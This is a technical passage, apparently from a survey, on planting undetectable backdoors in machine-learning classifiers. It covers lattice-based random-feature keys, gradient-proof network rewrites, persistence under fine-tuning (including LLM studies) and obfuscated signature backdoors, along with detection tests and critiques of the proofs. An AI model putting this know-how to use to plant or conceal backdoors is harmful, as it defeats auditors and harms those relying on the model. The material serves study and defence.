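They prove (Theorem 6.3) that under this assumption the construction is a backdoor for any data distribution and any constant $c$, provided the dimension and the accuracy parameters of the training method are polynomially related. Activate changes at most $d^{1/c}$ coordinates and moves the input by a Euclidean distance of $2d^{1/(2c)}$. With a million input coordinates and $c=3$, that is at most 100 coordinates and a distance of 20. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

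The margin assumption cannot hold at every point of a continuous input space. The sum varies continuously with $x$, so it passes through zero somewhere between an approved application and a denied one. This limitation is minor, because the theorem still covers every input that has a margin. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that Activate could handle the other inputs with standard methods for finding adversarial examples, which work well near the boundary.

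The proof also contains a small gap. It sets $\tau=d^{-r}$ with $r$ just above $a+10$. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) say in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that this choice is not carefully justified. Ignoring constants, the error is below the margin when $m^{a+1/2}<d^{\,r}$. If $m$ is about $d^3$, this requires $r>3a+1.5$, so $a+10$ is too small once $a$ exceeds 4.25. Since $r$ can be any constant, choosing a larger one repairs the proof.

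### Why the weights look random

The key stays hidden because of the difficulty of Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) defined in *Continuous LWE*. It is based on the older Learning With Errors problem, where the task is to find a secret vector of whole numbers from many random linear equations modulo $q$, each slightly wrong. Gaussian elimination would find the secret if the equations were exact, but no efficient method is known when they contain errors.

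In the continuous version, a solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$. Each $y$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and

$$z=\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $s$ is a secret vector and $e$ a small Gaussian error. The solver has to tell these pairs from pairs in which $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with $y$.

The vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to 0 have inner products with $s$ that cluster around whole numbers. Keeping only these vectors leaves thin parallel layers of points stacked along the direction of $s$, which Bruna and colleagues call "Gaussian pancakes". Goldwasser and colleagues instead keep the vectors with $z$ close to 1/2, because they need inner products close to half-integers.

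For a secret of length 20, the layers are 0.05 apart, while the cloud of points has a standard deviation of 1. Unless viewed along a direction almost exactly aligned with $s$, the points look like an ordinary Gaussian cloud. Even along $s$, the variance is almost the same as for a Gaussian, so detectors that look for directions of unusual variance fail. Bruna and colleagues also prove that algorithms using only averages over the samples need more than polynomial effort to detect the layers.

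Their main result is that an efficient algorithm for the continuous problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating worst-case lattice problems, such as finding the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, 2022) gives a direct reduction from ordinary Learning With Errors, so the continuous problem is hard if the shortest-vector problem is hard for classical computers.

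In $n$ dimensions, the proof of Bruna and colleagues requires a key of length at least $2\sqrt n$. A short key would be easy to find, because they also give a simple algorithm whose running time is exponential in the square of the key's length. The inner products also cannot be exact half-integers, because an efficient lattice algorithm solves the problem when there is no error.

If the secret were spread over all $d$ coordinates, Activate would have to change every one of them. Goldwasser and colleagues instead hide a smaller secret in $k=d^{1/c}$ randomly chosen coordinates and fill the others with fresh Gaussian numbers. The drawback is that security then depends on a problem with only $k$ dimensions, or 100 in the million-coordinate example. A larger $c$ would make both the change and the secret smaller.

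The proof of undetectability is a reduction. Suppose an efficient auditor $A$ can tell backdoored models from honest ones by reading the weights. A solver $B$ receives $m$ vectors, which are either all Gaussian or all from the pancake distribution with the same hidden key. It uses them as the first layer, draws the phases, fits the output weights on samples from $\mathcal{D}$, and gives the model to $A$. The model has exactly the distribution of Train's output if the vectors are Gaussian, and exactly that of Backdoor's output if they are from the pancake distribution. $B$ can therefore repeat $A$'s guess and distinguish the two kinds of vector with the same advantage. $B$ doesn't need the key for any of this, and it can also give $A$ the training data, so access to the data does not help the auditor.

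### One example gives away the key

Activate adds the same vector to every input. A customer who subtracts her original application from the cleaned one gets $x'-x=\mathsf{bk}$, which she can add to anyone else's application. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call this backdoor highly replicable. It still satisfies their formal definition of non-replicability, as does the checksum backdoor.

The subtraction also gives an auditor a way to detect the backdoor. She computes the inner product of the suspected key with every weight vector in the first layer. The fractional parts are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 in an honest network but cluster around 0.5 in the backdoored one. The chance that all 1,200 inner products in an honest network fall within 0.1 of a half-integer is about $0.2^{1200}$. The bank may already have the pair of inputs she needs, if a customer applied, was refused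 and applied again with the key added. Collins and colleagues raise the related risk that repeated use of one fixed offset could leave a pattern in the input logs.

Retraining the output layer does not remove the backdoor. The key reverses every feature, so it reverses the weighted sum for any choice of $w$, including one fitted by a method that certifies robustness. The backdoor survives as long as the new layer leaves a margin and keeps the same form. For example, if the bank added a constant $t$, the key would turn $u+t$ into $-u+t$, and the answer would flip only when $|u|>|t|$.

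If the first layer is retrained, however, a weight vector has to move only 0.025 along the direction of a key of length 20 for its inner product with the key to change from a half-integer to a whole number. It is not known whether ordinary training would move the weights that way. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the question open, and Collins and colleagues did not test it.

### Implementations

Van Harskamp built this backdoor and the ReLU variant described below for a master's thesis, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), and reported no loss of accuracy. Collins and colleagues measured the random-feature version in more detail, using ordinary scientific Python libraries. Their main network had 64 inputs, 1,200 hidden units and a key on 10 coordinates. It classified 68.8% of unaltered inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for an honest network.

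Adding the key flipped 86.9% of the answers. By the theorem, nearly all should flip, but Collins and colleagues had allowed the inner products to differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1, which is too much for 1,200 features. When they reduced this tolerance to 0.001, the rate rose to 99.8%.

Collins and colleagues also ran six statistical tests on the weights and outputs, and none found a difference between the backdoored and honest models at the 5% level. The tests also found no difference between pairs of honest models, which suggests that they do not raise false alarms. But they were not tried on a backdoor known to be detectable, so the results do not show that the tests can detect one. None of the tests is an attack on Continuous Learning With Errors, and Collins and colleagues caution that the sizes they used, at most 128 inputs and 40 key coordinates, may not be cryptographically meaningful.

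A random vector used as a fake key flipped 48.9% of the answers. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key. The result also suggests that the classifier is very fragile even without a backdoor. If a random shift flips the answer about half the time, an applicant who can query the model needs to try about two shifts to find one that gets her the loan.

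The fragility comes from the length of the key. With standard Gaussian weights, the features of two inputs half a unit apart have a correlation of only $e^{-2\pi^2/4}$, or about 0.007. The key in this experiment is 6.3 units long, and the hardness proof would not cover a much shorter one. This fits Bogdanov and colleagues' report that attackers without the key can do better than this backdoor.

### A variant for ReLU networks

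Goldwasser and colleagues see the construction as a template. It needs a natural distribution of random features and a second distribution that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the first. Whoever holds the second distribution's secret can control the features. Their other example uses hidden units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max(0,u)$. The classifier approves an input if the average over all units exceeds a threshold.

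Here Backdoor draws the weight vectors from a Gaussian whose variance is $1+\theta$ instead of 1 along a secret direction $\nu$, a unit vector with only $k$ non-zero entries. Activate adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input. For an input of length 1, the average is normally about $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.40. If the input is perpendicular to $\nu$, adding $\lambda\nu$ raises the variance of each inner product from 1 to $1+\lambda^2(1+\theta)$. With $\lambda=2$ and $\theta=1$, the variance is 9, so the average triples to 1.20 and passes any reasonable threshold. The backdoor can only change a denial to an approval.

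The key accounts for only part of this rise. In an honest network, adding any vector of length 2 perpendicular to the input already raises the average to 0.89, because longer inputs produce larger values in the hidden units.

Undetectability relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting extra variance along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. This hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture, which says that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph on $n$ nodes from one with a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other, if the group is much smaller than $\sqrt n$.

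The proof is only a sketch, and its parameters appear to be wrong. It allows $k$ to be any power of $d$ below $\sqrt d$, with $m$ proportional to $d$ and $\theta$ constant. Suppose $d$ and $m$ are both a million, $k=100$, $\theta=1$, and the key's entries are equal in size. An auditor can measure the variance of the weights attached to each input coordinate. For the 100 coordinates in the key, the variance is 1.01 instead of 1, with a sampling error of only about 0.0014. That difference is about seven standard errors, while the largest deviation among a million unaltered coordinates is typically about five. The test loses power when $k$ is well above $\sqrt m$, so a correct version would need a key that changes more coordinates.

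Choudhary and colleagues later adapted the sparse-PCA idea to pre-trained classifiers.

### Proofs of honest training

Cryptographic protocols let a company prove that it ran a given program on given data, without the customer repeating the work. If the bank demanded such a proof, Snoogle could supply a valid one, because it tampered only with the random numbers. It could even disclose those numbers, since they are the weights and phases of the first layer, which the auditor already has. She could rerun the training with them and get exactly the same classifier.

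A useful proof therefore has to cover the source of the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself, as part of the input. This protects the bank from Snoogle, but whoever supplies the numbers can plant a key, so a regulator or a customer would have to trust the bank. Alternatively, several servers could jointly generate the numbers using a coin-flipping protocol, which is safe as long as at least one of them is honest.

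Finally, they suggest that Snoogle prove it sampled the numbers correctly. Statistical tests on the numbers would not be enough, because the pancake distribution passes every efficient test if the hardness assumption holds. Snoogle could perhaps derive all its randomness from a short seed, using a pseudorandom generator that it and the bank have agreed on. Snoogle would then control only the seed, and finding one that produces the required half-integers seems infeasible. The bank would still have to trust the generator. Goldwasser and colleagues recall that Dual EC DRBG, a generator standardised by the US standards agency NIST, turned out to have a backdoor.

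All these schemes require Snoogle to do considerably more work than honest training does, though Goldwasser and colleagues hope this overhead will fall. They consider it more serious that the schemes apply only when the bank is buying computing power and already knows which algorithm it wants. A bank that also relies on Snoogle's expertise has no prescribed algorithm to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case to future work.

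## Networks that gradient descent cannot change

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor might try to damage it by training the classifier further on its own recent applications. Many buyers already do this to fit a model to their data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a short proof that a malicious trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves every weight unchanged. This rewriting protects the weights rather than the backdoor itself, and an auditor can easily see that the network has been rewritten.

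### Three copies and a vote

Let $w$ be the list of a network's weights and $\ell(w)$ its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on some data. Each step of gradient descent replaces $w$ with $w-\eta\nabla\ell(w)$. The gradient $\nabla\ell(w)$ lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes on its own, and $\eta$ is the step size. Under Definition 5.6 of the 2022 paper, a network is $\ell$-persistent to gradient descent if

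$$\nabla\ell(w)=0.$$

If the gradient is zero, the first step doesn't change the weights, so the gradient is still zero at every later step. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that one could instead require only that the gradient be small. That would be a much weaker guarantee, because the first step would move the weights slightly and the gradient at the new weights might be large.

Theorem 5.7 shows how to convert any network $N$ into a network $N'$ that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. $N'$ is one layer deeper and about three times as large, and building it takes time proportional to the size of $N$.

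The proof works with threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Let 1 mean "approve". $N'$ runs three copies of $N$ on the same application and approves it if at least two copies do. With $v_1,v_2,v_3$ as the copies' votes, the final gate checks whether

$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ge\tfrac32.$$

Changing a single weight inside one of the copies can change only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. If the threshold of the final gate changes instead, the votes still add up to 0 or 3, because the copies are identical, so any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same output. The coefficient of one vote can move from 1 to anything above $-1/2$ without changing the output. At $-0.4$, for example, three approvals add up to 1.6, which is still above the original threshold of $3/2$.

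No single weight affects the output on any input, so every partial derivative of the output is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the output is also zero. The bank can change the data, the labels or the loss function, and gradient descent will still leave the weights unchanged. Rounding errors do not change this, since any one weight can change by almost 3/2 without affecting the output.

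Snoogle can apply this construction to a classifier with the signature backdoor. $N'$ computes the same function as $N$, so the signing key still works and the backdoor is still black-box undetectable. But Definition 5.6 does not require a backdoor, and the same construction makes an honest classifier persistent too. A bank that received one could not update it with gradient descent, but would have no backdoor to fear.

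### How much depends on the threshold gates

Suppose the weighted sum in a threshold gate is 7.3 and the threshold is 7. Small changes to the weights leave the output at 1. A network of such gates therefore has zero gradient before anyone copies it, except on inputs where some sum exactly equals its threshold. These ties are common when inputs are bits and weights are whole numbers, and the three copies are there to deal with them. At a tie, a tiny change to one weight can flip one vote but not the majority. (A tiny change in two copies at once could flip the majority, but partial derivatives only consider one weight at a time.)

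Plain gradient descent cannot train threshold networks, so practitioners use gates with a useful slope. Their networks normally output a numerical score, and the last layer adds a trainable constant to it. The score's derivative with respect to that constant is 1, whatever the rest of the network contains, so some loss has a non-zero gradient. No network of this kind can therefore be persistent for every loss, however many copies it has.

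A very steep smooth gate does not always prevent gradient descent from changing the network. Let the final gate output $\sigma(10(v_1+v_2+v_3-1.5))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and the votes now vary smoothly with the weights. Three approvals give $\sigma(15)$, which is within a millionth of 1. If the bank labels this application "deny" and trains with squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to each vote is about 0.000006, so the weights barely change. If it trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative is about 10.

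The bank could also keep the threshold gates and use a straight-through estimator, which treats them as if they had a slope during training. The updates would then no longer follow the true gradient, so the theorem would not apply.

### Weight decay, pruning and distillation

The theorem covers every loss that depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. This excludes losses with weight decay, a common penalty that adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. The gradient of this term is $\lambda w$, so each step multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, which is 0.9999 when $\eta=\lambda=0.01$.

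If the decay also applies to the thresholds, both sides of each gate's comparison shrink by the same factor and no decision changes. The network then fails Definition 5.6, but its backdoor works as well as before. However, practitioners often exempt constants such as thresholds from decay. In that case, the coefficients of the final gate drop below 1/2 after about 6,900 steps, so three approvals no longer reach the threshold of 3/2 and the classifier denies everyone, if gates inside the copies have not failed sooner.

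The theorem also does not cover changes to many weights at once. If the bank adds random noise to all the weights, the vote helps a little. When each copy has an independent 10% chance of erring on an input, the majority errs 2.8% of the time. The vote does not help against pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, because the copies are identical and lose the same connections. Replacing the last layer removes the vote.

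The bank can also train a new network to imitate the old one's answers, a process called distillation, and the copy will contain neither the vote nor the verifier.

### Detecting a zero gradient

An auditor with the weights can recognise a persistent network by giving one application the wrong label and computing the gradient of the loss. The wrong label matters because honest training may have brought the gradient close to zero on correctly labelled data. Suppose an honest classifier puts the probability of approval at 0.99. With cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score has size 0.01 if the label is "approve" and 0.99 if it is "deny". For $N'$, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, whatever the label.

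Computing a gradient takes a few times as much computation as evaluating the network, so this test is an efficient distinguisher. It flags every persistent network, and its advantage equals the share of honest models that have a non-zero gradient on the chosen example. Unless that share is negligible, a backdoor whose networks are persistent for every loss cannot be white-box undetectable. The exception arises when Train itself produces networks with zero gradient, but a bank that accepted such a Train would know from the start that it could not fine-tune the result.

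The bank would probably notice even without an auditor. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an unsuspecting user who routinely adjusts the weights. That user would finish a training run with the same loss and weights as at the start.

A backdoor can persist under one particular loss and can still be white-box undetectable, because an honest training run that fully converges also ends where the gradient of its own loss is zero. Such persistence gives the backdoor little protection, since the gradient may not be zero on the bank's new data.

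White-box undetectability survives further training. Suppose the bank fine-tunes the delivered model on data unrelated to the key, and an auditor can then tell backdoored models from honest ones. She could have run the same fine-tuning on the delivered model herself, so the backdoor was not undetectable to begin with. The argument applies to any efficient post-processing, but it does not show whether Snoogle's key still works afterwards.

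Collins and colleagues propose training their random-feature network further, then measuring the flip rate and repeating the detectability tests after each pass. If the lattice assumption holds, the results of the detectability tests already follow from theory, and only the flip rate is uncertain. Given the gradient test, an undetectable backdoor that survives ordinary training has to keep working while the weights around it change.

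### A verifier that receives no gradient

The signature backdoor can come close to this without any copies. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the bank cannot produce validly signed inputs, so its training data never activate the verifier and the verifier's weights receive no gradient.

Suppose the verifier ends in a unit $v=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, where $a$ is 1 for a valid signature and zero or negative otherwise, and the classifier's score is $h(x)+Mv$ for some large number $M$. On an ordinary application, $v=0$. When $a$ is below zero, the ReLU is flat, so no gradient passes back into the verifier. The derivative of the score with respect to $M$ is $v$, which is also zero. Training therefore updates $h$ as usual and leaves the verifier and $M$ alone. (At exactly $a=0$ the ReLU has a corner, where standard software sets the slope to zero.)

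The key keeps working as long as $M$ is larger than the magnitude of any negative score that the retrained $h$ can produce. If those scores stay above $-20$, an $M$ of 100 is enough. The bank sees a model that learns normally, and the gradient of the whole network is not zero. An auditor who checked each weight would find a block whose gradient is always zero, though honest ReLU networks can also have inactive units. Even without checking gradients, she could recognise the verifier by reading it.

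Weight decay threatens the verifier more than the rest of the model, because no gradient from the data restores the weights it shrinks. Suppose $a$ is the sum of 1,000 checks minus 999, which is positive only when all the checks pass. If decay multiplies each check's coefficient by 0.9999 per step but leaves the constant 999 unchanged, then after eleven steps the sum is below 999 even when all the checks pass, and the verifier rejects every input.

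Snoogle's own customers also put the backdoor at risk. Their applications carry valid signatures, and the bank may add them to its training data, labelled "deny", once the loans have gone bad. On such an application, $a=1$, and both the score and the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $a$ are about 100. One training step on this application, with step size 0.01, lowers the constant in $a$ by about 1, which is enough to bring $a$ down to 0. The changes to the other weights lower it further. A single correctly labelled backdoored input could thus disable the backdoor. The difficulty of forging signatures does not prevent this, because the customer's signature is genuine.

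*ATAAT* (2026) makes a similar argument about backdoors in vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. It attributes persistence to weights that are dormant on clean data and so change little during later fine-tuning. This argument is weaker than the one from signatures because a weight that was dormant on the old tasks could become active on a new one, whereas an ordinary input would have to contain a forged signature to activate the verifier.

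### Three meanings of persistence

Definition 5.6 requires the weights to stay the same. Snoogle cares about its key, and the weights matter to it only as far as they affect whether the key works. A definition of behavioural persistence therefore has to name the post-processing and allow for some failures. Let $P$ be a procedure that takes a model and returns an altered one. Its description must include the data, the optimiser, the number of steps and the layers that it may change. A backdoor is behaviourally persistent under $P$ with failure rate $\delta$ if, for $h'=P(\tilde h)$,

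$$\Pr\bigl[h'(\mathrm{Activate}(x;\mathsf{bk}))=-h'(x)\bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over Backdoor, $P$ and an application $x$ drawn from the data, and Activate uses the original key. The failure rate $\delta$ can be interpreted only by comparing it with the failure rate of a fake key. In the random-feature network of Collins and colleagues, a fake key flipped about half the answers, so a $\delta$ of one half would mean that the real key worked no better than a fake one.

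If a network's gradient is zero for every loss on its outputs, gradient descent does not change its weights, so its failure rate stays the same. A backdoor can also be behaviourally persistent when the weights do change. For example, the random-feature backdoor persists when the bank refits the output layer and the new layer leaves a margin.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows experimentally how much the choice of $P$ matters for language models. After further training on programming and mathematics, the backdoor still worked 99–100% of the time. The rate was 67% when the training updated all the weights, left out data from the model's original task (sentiment classification), and had no safeguard against forgetting. Accuracy on the original task also fell, to 81%.

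A backdoor would be irremovable if no efficient procedure $P$ could disable it without a noticeable loss of accuracy. No backdoor meets this definition if the bank can run Train itself, because $P$ could discard the delivered model and train an honest one. Irremovability is therefore interesting only if $P$ must use fewer resources than learning from scratch. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) places the same condition on a useful defence. It proves that for some tasks, including those whose true labels nearly follow a shallow decision tree, an efficient procedure can remove every backdoor without first detecting it.

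Experiments can support behavioural persistence under the procedures tried, but irremovability is a claim about all efficient procedures. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, report that pruning, clipping the weights and adding noise to them failed to neutralise their image-classifier backdoor without making the model unusable. Another efficient procedure might still remove it.

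### Recent theory on fine-tuning

A 2026 theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues implies behavioural persistence for a restricted kind of retraining. Their model has the form $g(Ax)$, where the first layer $A$ is a random matrix that stays frozen and $g$ stands for all the later layers. The key is a vector $z$ of whole numbers for which $Az$ is almost zero, and Activate adds $z$ to the input. If the bank retrains the later layers into a new function $g'$ that stretches distances by a factor of at most $\beta$, then

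$$\|g'(A(x+z))-g'(Ax)\|\le\beta\,\|Az\|.$$

The key therefore still works, whatever data and loss the bank used. It makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output, which is not the same as reversing a decision. The proof that no one can do this without the key also still holds after retraining. It covers any efficient training of the later layers, as long as those layers neither stretch nor compress distances too much, so the bank's retraining can be treated as part of the original training.

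All this depends on the first layer staying frozen. In one experiment, where that layer had 100 inputs and 10 outputs, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a key with $\|Az\|$ of $1.6\times10^{-10}$, while the best of three attacks without the key reached 0.03. If further training moved every entry of $A$ by about 0.001 in a random direction, the key's $\|Az\|$ would typically rise to about 0.03, eliminating the key holder's advantage.

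Choudhary and colleagues tested the persistence of their backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers experimentally but did not prove it. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in some combinations of architecture and dataset than in others. They conclude that fine-tuning is unreliable as a defence on its own, which is reasonable for a bank that does not know how well it would work on its model. For the same reason, Snoogle could not rely on the backdoor surviving.

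For ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) analyses behavioural persistence one step at a time. Let $L$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and let $G$ be its gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the client's clean data, then after one step

$$L(w-\eta g)\approx L(w)-\eta\,\langle g,G\rangle.$$

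Training on clean data strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and weakens it when they point in opposite directions. For example, with a backdoor loss of 0.10, a step size of 0.01 and an inner product of $-1$, the predicted loss after one step is 0.11. The backdoor's chance of surviving therefore depends on how well the gradients agree and how low its loss is at the start. The paper calls the second factor the backdoor's strength, a term Bogdanov and colleagues use in a different sense.

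The approximation is local, as the paper acknowledges, because both gradients change as the weights move. A fine-tuning run may take thousands of steps, and the formula does not bound the failure rate at the end of the run.

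## Obfuscated networks that are both white-box undetectable and non-replicable

The signature backdoor is non-replicable, but anyone who opens the model file can see the verifier. The random-feature backdoor does not show in the weights, but a single example is enough to recover its key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They thought that obfuscating the signature backdoor's network to hide the verifier might make the backdoor harder to remove, but that the available guarantees for obfuscated programs were too weak to make it undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues later got both properties from those same guarantees by changing the definition of honest training.

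### What obfuscation guarantees

A program obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. Ideally, having the rewritten code would be no more useful than being able to query the program. Barak and colleagues formalised this ideal in 2001 and proved that no obfuscator achieves it for every program. They also proposed a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

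An indistinguishability obfuscator takes a Boolean circuit $C$, built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, and outputs a randomised circuit $iO(C)$ that gives the same output on every input. Its security guarantee covers any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ that have the same size and compute the same function. For every efficient distinguisher $A$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(iO(C_0))=1]-\Pr[A(iO(C_1))=1]\bigr|\le\mathrm{negl}(n).$$

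For example, "($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$)" and "($a$ and not $b$) or ($b$ and not $a$)" both test whether two bits differ. The first has four gates and the second has five, so the first gets a dummy gate to match. An auditor who receives an obfuscated version of one then cannot tell which formula it came from.

The guarantee applies only if the two circuits agree on every input. A clean classifier and one with the signature backdoor disagree on every validly signed input whose output the backdoor changes. The guarantee therefore does not cover them, even though no efficient auditor can find such an input.

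Another problem is that ordinary training, the baseline for undetectability, does not produce obfuscated circuits. Moitra, Mossel and Sandon used obfuscation to disguise a model that is wrong on almost everything outside its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues later wrote that such a model does not look like the output of a natural training algorithm, so it is not undetectable by their definition.

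### The honest pipeline

Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the honest baseline network is also obfuscated. In their "honest obfuscated pipeline", the honest trainer may use any training method but must then convert the network to a Boolean circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back to a network.

The network $f$ takes $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs a number in the same range. To turn it into a circuit, the trainer keeps only the first $k$ binary digits of each input. If the output of $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any input, this rounding changes the output by at most $L/2^k$. With $L=1{,}000$ and $k=36$, that is about 0.000000015.

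Converting the obfuscated circuit back into a ReLU network is harder, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, while binary digits jump from 0.0111… to 0.1000… as a number reaches one half. For an input of $d$ numbers, the new network evaluates the circuit on $2d+1$ copies of the input, each shifted by a different fraction of the last digit, and outputs the median of the results. Fewer than half of the copies can land too close to a jump, so the median is reliable. For a loan application with 40 numbers, the network contains 81 copies of the circuit.

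### A test that may be impossible to pass

Snoogle follows the same pipeline but changes the circuit before obfuscating it. The change uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a random $n$-bit seed into a $2n$-bit string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from $2n$ truly random bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

Snoogle draws a secret seed $s^*$, computes $r=G(s^*)$, and generates a signing key and a verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. It divides the input digits into three parts, $x=(w,s,\sigma)$. The leading digits of all the numbers form $w$, and the trailing digits have room for a seed $s$ and a signature $\sigma$. The backdoored circuit is

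$$C_r(w,s,\sigma)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } G(s)=r \text{ and } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk},w,\sigma)\text{ accepts},\\ C(w,s,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is an output that Snoogle fixes in advance, such as "approve". The backdoor key consists of $s^*$ and the signing key. Activate writes $s^*$ and a signature of $w$ into the trailing digits.

With only the signature check, valid signatures would always exist, so the backdoored circuit would compute a different function from the clean one and iO would not apply. With only the seed check, $s^*$ would be a password that a customer could copy from one cleaned application. Unlike the signature check, the seed check can be passed only if $r$ is an output of $G$, and nobody can efficiently tell from $r$ whether it is. If it is not, the backdoor never activates.

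Suppose the application has 40 amounts of up to a million dollars, the seed has 128 bits and the signature has 512. Each amount must then contain 16 hidden bits. If $w$ takes the first 20 binary digits of each amount, Activate changes no amount by more than a dollar, but the form has to accept amounts to about a thousandth of a cent. If the bank records whole cents, hiding 16 bits in an amount can change it by up to 655 dollars. The theorem avoids this trade-off by treating inputs as real numbers with as many digits as the backdoor needs.

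### The chain of models

The proof compares the honest and backdoored circuits indirectly, through a hypothetical intermediate circuit in which $r$ is a random string.

| Obfuscated circuit | How $r$ arises | Can the backdoor fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | There is no $r$ | No |
| Intermediate | $2n$ random bits | No, except with probability at most $2^{-n}$ |
| Backdoored | $G(s^*)$ for a secret seed $s^*$ | Yes |

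$G$ can output at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ strings of $2n$ bits, so a random $r$ is an output of $G$ with probability at most $2^{-n}$. This bound is 1 in 1,024 at $n=10$ and negligible at $n=128$. When $r$ is not an output of $G$, the intermediate circuit gives the same output as the honest one on every input, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in where $r$ came from. If an auditor could tell their obfuscated versions apart, she could also test whether a string was random or came from $G$. She would build the circuit around the string, obfuscate the circuit, convert it to a network and check which version it was. This would contradict the security of the generator.

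Adding the two steps bounds the auditor's total advantage:

$$\text{advantage}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{iO}+2^{-n}+\varepsilon_G,$$

where $\varepsilon_{iO}$ and $\varepsilon_G$ are the negligible advantages against the obfuscator and the generator. Converting the circuits back to networks does not help her, since she could do the conversion herself. Nor does knowing the original network $f$, because the argument holds for each fixed $f$.

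The published argument needs two repairs. Kalavasis and colleagues do not mention that the honest circuit must be padded with dummy gates to the size of the backdoored one. Without padding, iO does not apply, and the auditor might tell the circuits apart by file size. The honest trainer must therefore add enough padding to account for a signature verifier and a generator. The intermediate circuit in the appendix also tests the seed against $G(r)$ instead of $r$, apparently a misprint.

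Converting the circuit back to a network raises a subtler problem. The conversion theorem requires the circuit's output to change little when an input changes in its last digit. The backdoored circuit doesn't meet this requirement, since one wrong digit invalidates the signature. The backdoor still works because Activate outputs numbers with exactly $k$ digits. In the 40-number example, 80 of the 81 shifted copies then have the correct digits, so the median is $c$.

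### Changes to the definitions

Kalavasis and colleagues keep the 2022 definitions of black-box and white-box undetectability but change the definition of a backdoor. They measure how far an input is altered by the largest change to any one of its numbers, whereas the 2022 definition allows any norm. They also require the backdoored model's answer on the altered input to differ from the honest model's answer on the original input, $h(x)$, instead of from its own answer there, $\tilde h(x)$. This second change makes sense only if Backdoor starts from a particular honest network, as it does in their construction. The two requirements are equivalent wherever $h$ and $\tilde h$ agree, which is almost everywhere.

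The first version of *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) departed further from the 2022 paper by defining undetectability through a single algorithm, Plant, which takes a network $f$ and a bit. $\mathrm{Plant}(f,1)$ outputs a backdoored network, while $\mathrm{Plant}(f,0)$ outputs a clean one that computes nearly the same function as $f$. The backdoor was white-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher could tell the two outputs apart.

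Under that definition, whoever designs the backdoor also designs the clean network used for comparison. A bank that trains networks in the usual way would never produce $\mathrm{Plant}(f,0)$, so it would learn little from knowing that the two outputs look alike. The revised paper makes the obfuscation step part of Train, which restores the 2022 definition and makes the assumption explicit. In the conference version, Kalavasis and colleagues write that a backdoor with both properties is unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures.

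### What the signatures still guarantee

The non-replicability game is the same as in 2022. The attacker chooses both inputs, so it can win by walking from an approved application to a denied one. As a result, even the version with only a seed check satisfies the definition for an ordinary classifier, although a customer could copy the seed.

Kalavasis and colleagues say that non-replicability follows directly from the security of the signatures, but the 2022 proof does not apply to their obfuscated networks. In that proof, the ideal attacker replaces the verification key in the model with one of its own. When the model is obfuscated, the ideal attacker cannot find the verification key, so it cannot replace it.

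A more direct claim is easy to prove: a customer who has bought many cleaned applications cannot produce a new one with a valid signature. If she could, a forger who has $\mathsf{vk}$ and can request signatures could choose a seed, build and obfuscate the backdoored circuit, and use the requested signatures to supply her with cleaned applications. Her new application would then contain a forgery. "New" here means different within the first $k$ digits, because the circuit ignores later ones and a customer can change those freely.

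Obfuscation is needed to hide the signature check. Kalavasis and colleagues say it is also essential for non-replicability, since the signing key would otherwise be visible in the network. This seems to be a mistake, because the circuit contains only the verification key and the original signature backdoor was non-replicable without obfuscation.

### Language models

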